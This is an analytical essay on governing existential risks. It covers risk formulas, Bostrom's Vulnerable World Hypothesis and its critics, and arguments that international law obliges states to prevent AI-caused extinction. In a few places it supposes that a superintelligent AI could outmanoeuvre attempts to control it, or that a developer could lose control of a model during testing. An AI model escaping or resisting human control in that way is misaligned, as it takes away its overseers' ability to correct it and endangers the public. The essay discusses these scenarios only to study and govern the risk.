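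Maas later helped take these ideas to the UK government. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (2021), Maas, Cooke and colleagues commented on its plans for a national resilience strategy. They welcomed the strategy's attention to vulnerabilities as well as hazards, but noted that its vision was about coping with uncertainty in general, while some of its policies seemed to focus on identifying specific risks and responding to emergencies.

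### Whether superintelligent AI is an exception

Liu and colleagues make an exception for a few hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter and the only defence is to deal with the hazard itself. Their examples are the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living, and a physics experiment that makes this part of space uninhabitable.

They do not say whether superintelligent AI belongs in this group, but they accept that it would be enough to cause an existential outcome, which suggests that it does. In their account of the debate, such a system would be more capable than people could ever be, and would outmanoeuvre any attempt to persuade, control or coerce it. But they think that research focused on superintelligence misses much of the danger. Less capable AI could spread propaganda, automate cyberattacks and put many people out of work. None of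 this would cause extinction directly, but it could damage international cooperation or provoke rushed regulation, and leave governments less able to deal with other threats.

A physics accident would need nothing from society to cause extinction, whereas an AI, as Vermeer's team at RAND noted, would need control of physical systems. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a report for the UN disaster-risk office and the International Science Council, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) are particularly concerned about AI systems that control critical infrastructure, military systems or other significant resources. People decide whether to grant that control. A law that kept AI out of nuclear command, for example, would reduce exposure even if it did not make the AI itself safer.

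Superintelligent AI therefore falls under the exception only if it can get around every such limit. Otherwise, policy can address hazard, vulnerability and exposure.

### Using the schemes to design an institution

The typology of vulnerabilities gives only general guidance on what a new agency should do, whom it should employ and what powers it should have. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, gives more specific guidance because its scheme (critical system, spread mechanism, failure of prevention or mitigation) directly covers what went wrong. A pandemic that began because a government underfunded veterinary surveillance would call for more animal-health monitoring, while one that began because a laboratory accidentally released a pathogen would call for better laboratory oversight.

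The legal scholars look for failures at three levels: individuals, institutions, and the arrangements above institutions. In the laboratory case, a worker may lack skill, the laboratory may have too few staff, and outside monitoring may be too weak to notice these problems. Their main example of institutional failure is the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, and people moved back and forth between the industry and its regulator. A government that sets up a safety regulator should therefore keep it separate from the ministry that promotes the industry.

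Analysing how a threat spreads helps identify the powers an agency needs. A biological virus and a computer worm both copy themselves and travel through networks that people have built. An agency meant to contain either one needs the authority to close connections quickly, whether flights or data links.

Avin and colleagues also matched six remedies to the systems they protect and the kinds of spread they address. Producing food without sunlight would help after any catastrophe that blocks the sun, whereas asteroid deflection helps with only one of these catastrophes. This is a reason to look closely at alternative food but, as Avin and colleagues say, not enough to give it priority, because probability, cost and effectiveness also matter. They did not extend their tables to failures of prevention and mitigation, because these would divide the scenarios too finely, so the part of the scheme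 that would be most useful for designing an institution is the least developed.

Stauffer and colleagues began with a UN list of 302 hazards and asked experts which could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. They then picked the ten on which the experts agreed most. All 26 respondents who assessed international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while respondents split 38 to 39 on flash floods. But agreement is a doubtful guide to severity. Harmful algal blooms made the top ten alongside nuclear winter, although the effects of blooms that the report describes are mainly illness, dead fish and economic losses.

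More useful for designing an institution is their list of ten traits that such hazards tend to share, each matched to a weakness in governance and a past disaster. Four of them are:

| Trait of the hazard | Weakness in governance | Past case |
|---|---|---|
| It grows exponentially | Preparation is inadequate | Ebola in West Africa, 2014–2016 |
| Its effects cascade across sectors | Agencies coordinate badly | Fukushima, 2011 |
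| It exceeds established capacity | Responders cannot cope | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| It comes from technology | Rules lag behind research | Experiments that made bird flu more transmissible, 2011 |

Not every hazard has every trait (a volcanic eruption does not come from technology), so the list works best as a set of questions to ask about a proposed agency, such as whether it could act before an outbreak doubled several times and whether it could give instructions to other ministries. Stauffer and colleagues argue that central parts of government will probably have to take charge of such risks, instead of adding them to emergency agencies' work. They also recommend looking for "circuit-breakers", actions that slow or stop a disaster's growth, but do not name any.

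Survey respondents pointed out that AI and climate change were missing from the UN list. The report treats AI both as an existential risk and as a process that can worsen other hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures, and was meant to influence the next version of the list. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) contains 281 hazards. In their summary of changes to the technological hazards, UNDRR-ISC (2025) list no AI hazard. They add tunnel failure, reorganise the cyber hazards, and fold the entry on internet-connected devices, one of the ten from the survey, into new entries on types of cyberattack. UN systems for tracking disaster losses use this list, so losses from unlisted hazards are harder to record.

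### What the multiplication sign implies

Liu and colleagues say in a note that their formula is not mathematically valid and only expresses how the variables are related. It is still worth testing, because multiplying the factors has definite implications. The most obvious is that the risk is close to zero if any one factor is, which makes sense for an earthquake in an empty desert.

A single self-sufficient refuge out of the hazard's reach could prevent extinction. Average exposure is therefore the wrong measure for extinction, though it would be a reasonable one for estimating deaths.

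The multiplication sign also fits poorly with the claim about small shocks. If "hazard" means the size of the shock, a tiny shock produces a tiny risk, even in a fragile society, which contradicts that claim. The formula works better if each factor is a probability, as in p = c × g × e. Suppose that a minor shock has a 90% chance of happening this century, a 50% chance of then reaching a critical system, and a 2% chance of then leading to extinction. The risk is 0.9%. A hazard that would certainly kill everyone but has only a 0.1% chance of happening poses one ninth of that risk. These numbers are invented, and if the 2% were 0.02%, the minor shock would pose only about one eleventh of the risk of the larger hazard. The case for worrying about boring apocalypses therefore depends heavily on the vulnerability factor.

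Another difficulty is that the factors affect each other. If better flood defences halve a city's vulnerability but cause its population to double, the product does not change. The categories also overlap. Liu and colleagues describe AI as posing existential hazards, but they also list it as an indirect exposure and, when its goals conflict with human interests, as an intentional vulnerability. An analyst who entered it under all three headings would count the same danger several times. Sundaram and Mani leave exposure out when they restate the formula, which suggests that even sympathetic readers do not always find it necessary.

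Some of the factors can be measured in particular cases. Geologists can estimate how often large eruptions happen, planners can count the people who live near a fault, and engineers can test how much shaking a building withstands. No comparable test exists for civilisation as a whole, and Sundaram and Mani note that very few events in history have killed even 10% of humanity. For AI, a government could count the power stations that accept commands over the internet. This would usefully measure one kind of exposure, but nobody knows how to turn it into a probability of extinction.

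## Bostrom's four ways to survive dangerous inventions

Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for a weakness in human systems. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses it more narrowly for the danger of a new technology that would probably devastate civilisation because nobody has enough control over how people use it. He considers four ways to survive such a technology, which differ mainly in whether someone would need the power to control research, motives, individuals or states.

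### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. He thinks humanity has avoided black balls by luck rather than careful policy.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

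- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many actors want money, power or status, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

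Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. That share of the population is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because people might reasonably accept drastic measures to prevent disasters much smaller than extinction. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think that inventions pose little risk of extinction.

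### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Who causes the devastation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups, because mass destruction has become easy | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials |
| 2a | A few powerful actors with strong incentives to do great harm | Whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | Very many actors, each with an incentive to do slight harm | Greenhouse gases warm the planet several times as much as they really do |
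| 0 | Well-meaning actors who overlook a hidden danger | A physics experiment destroys the planet |

Whether a weapon creates a type 1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to make and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

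Type 0 covers only bad luck. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. A similar mistake about whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere might have ended life in 1945. But if the scientists building that bomb had known of a 1% chance of this and gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, the case would fit type 2a, because rivalry would have driven the decision.

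Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent AI in type 2a for the same reason. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Type 2a therefore fits this race better than any label in the three-layer scheme.

### The four responses

Bostrom hypothesizes that devastation becomes extremely likely if technology keeps advancing and the three features of the default condition persist. He derives the responses by considering the removal of each of these four conditions in turn.

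| Response | Types it could stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict technological development | All, if the halt were complete | A complete halt is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster |
| Change people's motives | 2a in part; 1 and 2b only slightly | Too many people would have to change |
| Build extremely effective preventive policing | Much of 1 and some of 2b | It does not remove states' own incentives to do harm |
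| Build strong global governance | 2a and 2b, and 1 where some states refuse to police | States may not agree in time |

A complete halt would require ending inventive activity almost everywhere, and Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation. But he favours selective limits, a category that would include the proposed US ban on superintelligence. His version is "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium with lasers and promote the monitoring of disease outbreaks. This can gain time, but it does not solve cases where protection remains much harder than destruction.

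Changing motives is most promising when only a few actors matter. A nuclear stand-off would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives is much less promising for type 2b. Suppose a harmful practice saves each person who adopts it a fraction of their income, and civilisation is devastated if half the world adopts it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might tempt half of humanity. Even if people became twice as altruistic, so that it took 2% to tempt them, this would help only where the saving was between 1% and 2%.

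Preventive policing means watching people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. It is rarely necessary against pollution, because a government can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. It might even do harm in type 2a cases. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda.

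Strong global governance could take the form of powerful international institutions or a single dominant state. Either could ban destructive uses of a technology in every country and send inspectors to check compliance. The record is discouraging. The Cold War powers spent more than 10 trillion dollars on nuclear arms and achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort. But states did agree to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

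Bostrom concludes that policing and governance together would deal with most vulnerabilities. Type 0 is the obvious exception because, by definition, its actors would go ahead even if they coordinated perfectly. Policing and governance would help there only if someone first recognised the danger.

### Cheap nuclear weapons under each response

In Bostrom's main thought experiment, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

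Restricting the technology would start with secrecy. Szilard could not persuade colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and the explanation would spread the secret. If the government closed every physics department, expelled students would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. No one could remove all the glass, metal and batteries from circulation either.

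Changing motives would not be enough either. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, it has about 8,000 members. Halving that number would leave 4,000, and a few hundred might be enough to devastate civilisation if each destroyed one city.

Policing would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If all 8,000 tried and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 cities would still be destroyed. Bostrom therefore imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious activity for officers, who review it and can send police or a drone. He estimates that this would cost 140 dollars per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. False alarms would be a serious problem. Software that wrongly flagged one person in a thousand would flag 8 million innocent people, a thousand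 for every real plotter.

This case needs both policing and global governance. Governance alone would not stop individuals from making bombs at home, but without it, any state that refused to monitor its citizens could become a haven for attackers.

Bostrom thinks such a surveillance system would take many years to build, but the warning might come only days or hours ahead. One option he discusses is to build it in advance and leave it mostly unused. He accepts that this would be a system for "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could misuse.

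### What Bostrom does and does not claim

After Bostrom presented these ideas in a TED talk, the technology news site Futurism reported that he thought mass surveillance would be necessary to save humanity. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, said in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* that he had argued in favour of it. Some scholars read him similarly. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, describe him as advocating extensive exceptional measures.

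Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says the hypothesis provides a reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether it outweighs the reasons against. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and better protection for whistleblowers.

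The misreading is still understandable. The paper's summary for policymakers says that a general defence against type 1 technologies would need real-time worldwide surveillance, and that in some scenarios it would have to be in place before the invention. Someone who accepts this has a reason to start building such a system without knowing whether any black ball exists.

### Hanson's doubts

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, responded to a prepublication version of Bostrom's paper. He said he had not yet seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, a co-author of the three-layer scheme, who had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

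This is useful evidence against a steady trend, but the hypothesis requires only one sufficiently bad discovery. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who said that the atomic bomb would never go off, even though he had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well. Nielsen also describes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such a discovery is extremely unlikely even if the default condition persists. Nielsen treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum. The lack of a trend should move people somewhat towards the friendly end, but it is hard to say how far, because we can infer little about unknown weapons from past ones.

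Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". In some extreme scenarios too much governance causes the disaster, and nobody knows how to weigh these against scenarios in which too little does. Bostrom said almost nothing about the downsides, partly because they were already well known, and Hanson replied that anyone who looks for new benefits of governance should look for new harms too. In the published paper, Bostrom fairly adds that this silence does not mean the objections are weak, but he still does not weigh the harms of governance against its benefits.

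### Further responses

*Metatechnological Mapping and the Ye Wenjie Effect* (Ćirković, 2025), a comment in the journal that published Bostrom's paper, proposes two additions. The first is a map of possible technologies and how they depend on each other, so that people can find the black balls and leave them in the urn. Ćirković compares this to the mental map that lets a mechanic repair a car without replacing every part.

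Such a map would make selective restrictions far more practical, and it might reveal some type 0 dangers. It could also show attackers where to look. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by spreading dangerous information. According to Nielsen, early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several people to found what became the leading AI companies.

Ćirković's second proposal is to shrink the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism and deradicalising its victims and followers. He argues that totalitarianism radicalises people, and names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. If he is right, surveillance could be self-defeating, because creeping totalitarianism would radicalise more people and so create a need for more surveillance. He supports this mainly with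 the novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, rather than data on would-be mass killers.

Bostrom estimated that halving the residual would cut type 1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Suppose that 10,000 people would use some future weapon, and that the number of attacks needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group helps only if more than 5,000 attacks are needed, which has a probability of about 7.5%. Cutting the group by 90% would reduce the risk by a quarter, which would be worthwhile but would not replace the other responses.

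### Response risk

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp use Bostrom's paper as a leading example of response risk, the danger that a remedy does more harm than good. They argue that governments habitually use threats to extend their power, a tendency they call the "Stomp Reflex". The US Congress, for instance, passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions came to support a vast surveillance network. Cremer and Kemp argue that no other threat could justify a greater extension of power than human extinction.

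They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers controlled for severity. Part of the reason may be that weak governments both rely on emergency powers and handle disasters badly. A more direct objection is that there is little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. Cremer and Kemp add that the armed forces, technology companies and powerful states that would run the surveillance often create the dangerous technologies themselves.

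Bostrom anticipated part of this. He accepts that either remedy could make civilisation more vulnerable, and suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before the system can operate. He also argues that a careful project started in calm times might pre-empt a worse one started in a crisis. This argument works only if someone would otherwise build the worse system.

Recent developments make that more plausible. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has made surveillance much cheaper and less labour-intensive, and several US police departments have used systems that try to predict crime. In an interview with UnHerd, Bostrom described how AI could work out what every citizen thinks of the government and tailor propaganda to each one. These examples do not show that AI can find a handful of would-be mass killers among billions of people.

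Policing AI agents could raise the same problem. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) raises the possibility of using AI systems to police other AI agents, but acknowledges that harmful behaviour is hard to define in such opaque systems and that the policing agents could themselves be abused.

Cremer and Kemp would rather stop dangerous technologies and put proposed remedies to citizens' assemblies. Bostrom called stopping all technological development "hardly realistic", and they wrongly accuse him of saying this about bans on particular technologies. Their stronger criticism is that he neglects evidence that bans can work, such as a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research into weather modification as a weapon. A ban would be harder to enforce on a weapon that anyone could make at home. Public deliberation would also be difficult if, as with easily made nuclear weapons, explaining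 the danger meant revealing how to cause it.

Hobson and Corry ask who would decide what protecting "humanity" requires, and fear it would be a global security elite acting within existing hierarchies. Bostrom's argument does not rule this out. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become dominant and impose a solution on everyone else.

### Why resilience has little place

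Each of the four responses removes a condition under which a black ball would devastate civilisation. Resilience instead makes the technology less devastating, and a technology that society can withstand is not a black ball. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a vulnerability ends once people can affordably prevent unacceptable damage. He also recommends work on air filters and public health, but treats it as part of steering technological development.

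The 15% threshold also excludes resilience in the sense of recovery. Refuges and food stores might help survivors rebuild after 1.2 billion deaths, but the devastation would already have happened. Bostrom mentions but sets aside a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, under which these measures would matter more.

Bostrom's list leaves out resilience, which can reduce the need for political control. Suppose that 8,000 people each try to release a pathogen that could kill billions. Even if the police had a 99.99% chance of stopping each one, there would be a 55% chance that at least one succeeded. Now suppose that vaccines and air filters limited each outbreak to 10 million deaths. It would take 120 successful attacks to reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths, so the police could keep deaths below it by stopping just over 98.5% of the attackers. The remaining outbreaks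 could still kill hundreds of millions, but the state would have less reason to put everyone under camera surveillance if it didn't have to stop every attacker.

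## Whether international law already obliges states to prevent AI extinction

Bostrom's policing and global governance would require powers that states have never agreed to create. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to act against extinction from AI, even without a new treaty. Their argument has four steps:

1. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, but the risk is not zero and the harm would be irreversible.
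2. Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty does not excuse states from acting against serious or irreversible harm. This is a general principle of international law, so it applies to AI as well as to pollution.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including those that private companies create. When a threat is grave but uncertain, this duty includes precaution.
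4. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction.

### Whether precaution is binding law

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The declaration is not a treaty, but treaties on the climate, the sea and biodiversity also provide for precaution. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states.

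Druzin and colleagues extend the precautionary principle to AI by pointing to its use in public health. A World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement lets members adopt provisional health measures when the evidence is insufficient, and an EU court has applied the principle to health and consumer safety as well as the environment. They add that the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, and argue that its principles are therefore relevant to other technologies that threaten people.

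Their footnotes contain good evidence against this step. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle covers only the environment. The WTO's appeal body found in 1998 that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". In 2006 a WTO panel added that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law.

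The International Court of Justice has since addressed the question in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court listed precaution among several guiding principles for interpreting other rules, and said that within the climate treaties these principles are not "standalone obligations". UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary from a UN information office, says the principle applies "in full", which is stronger than the court's wording.

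The opinion does offer another basis for a duty, because the court held that customary law obliges states to prevent significant harm to the environment. Jutta Brunnée explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025) that the court also treated precaution as an integral part of the care this duty requires. Although the opinion itself is not binding, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* notes, the customary rules it describes bind states.

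Human extinction caused by AI is not obviously environmental harm. However, the court derived the environmental duty partly from a broader rule in its 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, which concerned naval mines in Albanian waters. Under that rule, a state must not knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights. A government that allowed a reckless AI project could endanger people in every other country. The argument would be stronger if it started from this rule and used precaution to decide how careful a government must be. A court would still have to accept that the rule covers AI.

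### The right to life and uncertain threats

The right to life appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in the European and American human rights conventions, and Druzin and colleagues also regard it as customary law. It forbids states to kill arbitrarily, but this prohibition does not directly bind the companies that build most frontier AI. Druzin and colleagues therefore rely on a state's "positive" duty to protect people from threats that others create.

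The threat does not have to come from a person. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, so a government could not escape it by arguing that a machine would cause the deaths. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also advised that states can be responsible when activities within their territory cause significant damage to people outside it.

It is harder to show that the duty covers a threat as uncertain as extinction from AI. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European court required "a real and immediate risk" that the authorities knew about or should have known about. Druzin and colleagues respond that this test was for threats to particular individuals. For threats to society at large, they cite General Comment 36 of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant. The comment requires states to guard against "reasonably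 foreseeable" threats, and a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. It also endorses precaution against environmental degradation, climate change and unsustainable development. Druzin and colleagues also cite European cases about a waste site and a reservoir near people's homes.

Another case they cite, *Daniel Billy v. Australia*, supports their argument less than it seems to. The committee considered a complaint from Torres Strait Islanders about threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead, which suggests that a threat need not be imminent. But it found no violation of the right to life, because Australia still had time to protect or relocate the islanders. A government that expects dangerous AI to be years away could likewise argue that it still has time to act.

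These cases also concerned familiar hazards. The ICJ demanded a stringent standard of care for the climate partly because the risk was "indisputably established", and the risk of extinction from AI is not. But the court also held that the required care increases with both the probability and the severity of harm, and no harm is more severe than extinction. "Plausible indications" of a serious risk are enough to trigger the duty. Someone still has to decide which indications are plausible, because otherwise any sufficiently alarming scenario would create a legal duty.

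Judges have already faced this problem with the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Critics claimed that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, and some asked courts to stop it. *Safeguarding the Far Future* (Arvidsson 2023), a doctoral thesis in law, uses the dispute to design a better form of review. The dispute was hard to judge because only a small group of specialists could follow the physics, disinterested experts were scarce, and a court might have no estimate of the probability of disaster.

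Arvidsson proposes that reviewers ask whether the safety assessment is reliable, without trying to settle the competing theories or the probability of extinction. They would look for bias, neglect and outside influence among the scientists and their organisation, and for flawed theory or incomplete knowledge in their work. Finding an assessment unreliable would not automatically lead to a ban. This approach would suit AI well, because developers often assess their own models, and a judge can tell whether the testers were independent without knowing how likely extinction is. It would be less helpful where experts still disagreed after a sound assessment.

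### What a state would have to do

Druzin and colleagues take the content of the duty from European cases on dangerous activities. A state must regulate the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity, and must make those involved take practical steps to protect people. It has some freedom to choose how. If an AI system caused deaths short of extinction, the state would also have to investigate and prosecute the people responsible. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to later work, so their argument does not establish whether a legislature should license large training runs or ban them.

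The ICJ treats the duty to prevent harm as a duty of conduct, so states must use all means reasonably available to them but do not have to succeed. Brunnée points out that a state can breach this duty whether or not harm follows. This is essential when the harm is extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim afterwards.

It is hard to tell when a state has done enough. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, finds that the ICJ's opinion gives little guidance. In the *Urgenda* case, the Dutch Supreme Court required the government to cut emissions by 25% from 1990 levels by 2020, but few courts elsewhere have followed it. Judge Nolte of the ICJ rejected deriving fixed targets from customary law alone, because courts would then be making climate policy.

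Mayer thinks courts could instead look at several signs together, such as whether a state assesses risks, sets targets and carries out its own plans. Repeated failures would create a presumption that the state was not taking due care, which it could rebut. For the climate, many of these signs come from treaties that require national plans and emissions inventories. A court judging AI policy would have far fewer standards to apply, although it could still ask whether a government had assessed the danger at all.

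Druzin and colleagues would also shift the burden of proof, requiring developers to show that their products are safe. They cite a dissenting ICJ judge, Christopher Weeramantry, who argued that the party creating a danger often has most of the information about it. They concede that this reading of the principle lacks sufficient international support, and the ICJ declined to shift the burden in a 2010 case about pulp mills.

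Their version is also too strict. They would keep AI products off the market until developers fully understood the potential adverse effects, including any existential threat. Nobody understands today's frontier models that well, so this would ban all of them. It would also come too late in some cases, since a developer could lose control of a model during testing.

### Who could enforce the duty

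Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it already has courts and committees that hear complaints. Climate campaigners have had some success before these bodies. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found that critical gaps in Swiss climate policy breached the state's obligations, though it relied on the right to private and family life instead of the right to life.

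These bodies have little power over the two leading AI countries, and this is the largest gap in enforcement. The United States has ratified the covenant but does not let individuals bring complaints to the Human Rights Committee. China has signed the covenant but never ratified it. Neither is a party to the European convention. Campaigners could therefore win a case against a European government without affecting most frontier developers.

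Other states might bring a claim instead. The ICJ held that every state has a legal interest in protecting the climate system, so even a state that has not suffered harm may invoke these obligations. If the same applied to AI, a small country with no AI industry could bring a claim against a powerful country. But the ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction.

That leaves political pressure, and Druzin and colleagues expect states that violate human rights to damage their reputations. According to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026), Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in September that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, and called on states to agree on red lines. His call adds to the pressure, but asking states for new limits is weaker evidence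 that they already have a duty than accusing them of breaching one would be.

Legal advocates would also have to prepare the cases. *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024) is the first empirical study of lawyers and other legal advocates who work on existential risk, based on 53 interviews and fieldwork inside the Legal Priorities Project. These advocates use what Bliss calls the "priorities methodology", a formal process for choosing the goals and strategies with the most impact while limiting cognitive bias. Bliss considers this an innovation but sees tension between it and mobilising a broader movement.

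The advocates also struggle to get politicians' attention. One interviewee reported that lawmakers often ask how they can think about existential risk with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat". Accountability to future generations is difficult too, because they cannot give the advocates instructions. A claim under the right to life would avoid part of this problem, since living people could bring it to protect their own lives.

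### Whether precaution could count against the remedy

Critics object that the precautionary principle gives no clear direction. In *Laws of Fear*, Cass Sunstein argued that the principle threatens to be paralysing, because it can forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between. John McGinnis makes a similar criticism about AI. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while experts do not agree that it poses an existential risk, so governments should wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin warn that precautionary rules would hold back economic growth and social progress.

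Druzin and colleagues reply that the Rio Declaration's call for cost-effective measures means reaching a goal as cheaply as possible, not weighing the goal against every benefit given up. They add that Sunstein himself accepts precaution against potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Against the argument for waiting, they cite the small island states that called for climate action in 1991, when the science was less firm than it is now. Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

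These are good replies to someone worried about slower growth, but they are less effective when the remedy could itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose a strict worldwide halt would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 2% to 1%, but the surveillance needed to enforce it would add a 2% risk of permanent tyranny. The halt would reduce extinction risk but increase overall existential risk, which includes permanent tyranny. Because the evidence for both dangers is uncertain, precaution alone cannot settle the choice.

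The right to life can also support arguments both for and against a halt. A 2021 UNESCO recommendation encourages states to use AI to protect life, for example by mitigating disease outbreaks, and a halt might delay such uses. A government would therefore have to compare the risks of acting and not acting, which is much of what the critics wanted.

The precautionary principle is better established as a defence for states that choose to regulate. The jurist James Crawford read it as a justification for regulating before the evidence is clear. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's Appellate Body held that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted imports of dangerous AI systems could use this reasoning to defend itself against a challenge under trade law. This is the best-supported part of the argument, but it only permits states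 to act and does not oblige them to.

### What existing treaties and bodies cover

Earlier legal work assumed the opposite. Wilson (2013), in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies Through International Law*, argued that bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI did not fit neatly into existing treaty regimes, leaving countries more or less free to develop them, and proposed a new international regulatory regime. If Druzin and colleagues are right, countries were less free than Wilson thought. But a general duty of care does not provide inspectors or technical standards, so there would still be a case for a treaty.

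*The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2019) found that no international law directly governed the development of high-level machine intelligence, its term for very advanced AI. For cyberwarfare, it found only a non-binding manual endorsed by NATO members and an agreement among six other states. Talks on autonomous weapons had produced no rules. The UN's telecommunications agency held annual meetings on AI but had no direct mandate to regulate it.

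This finding is now out of date. The main international instruments since then are:

| Instrument or body | Year | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | 2021 | Sets non-binding standards |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Commits 28 countries, including the US and China, to cooperate on AI risks |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Binds companies in the EU market and bans some uses |
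| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2024 | Binds the states that join to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue on AI | 2025 | Assess the evidence and bring governments together, without power to make binding rules |

The Council of Europe's convention is the first binding international treaty on AI risks. It requires members to consider a moratorium or ban on AI uses incompatible with human rights, but Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address existential risk. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), many researchers consider such efforts insufficient because advanced AI still faces less oversight than other high-risk sectors.

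Older treaties may cover some of the gap. Opinio Juris' *Military AI and Common Article 1* (2026) argues that states' duty to "ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions already requires them to take reasonable measures, from the design stage, against foreseeable violations by military AI. This duty could make AI weapons safer, but it would not cover a civilian laboratory that lost control of a model.

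A treaty can cover a hazard and still be weak in practice. When Rhodes and Kemp made their map, the organisation overseeing the chemical weapons ban had about 500 staff and carried out inspections, while the biological weapons convention had a support unit of three people and no system for checking compliance.

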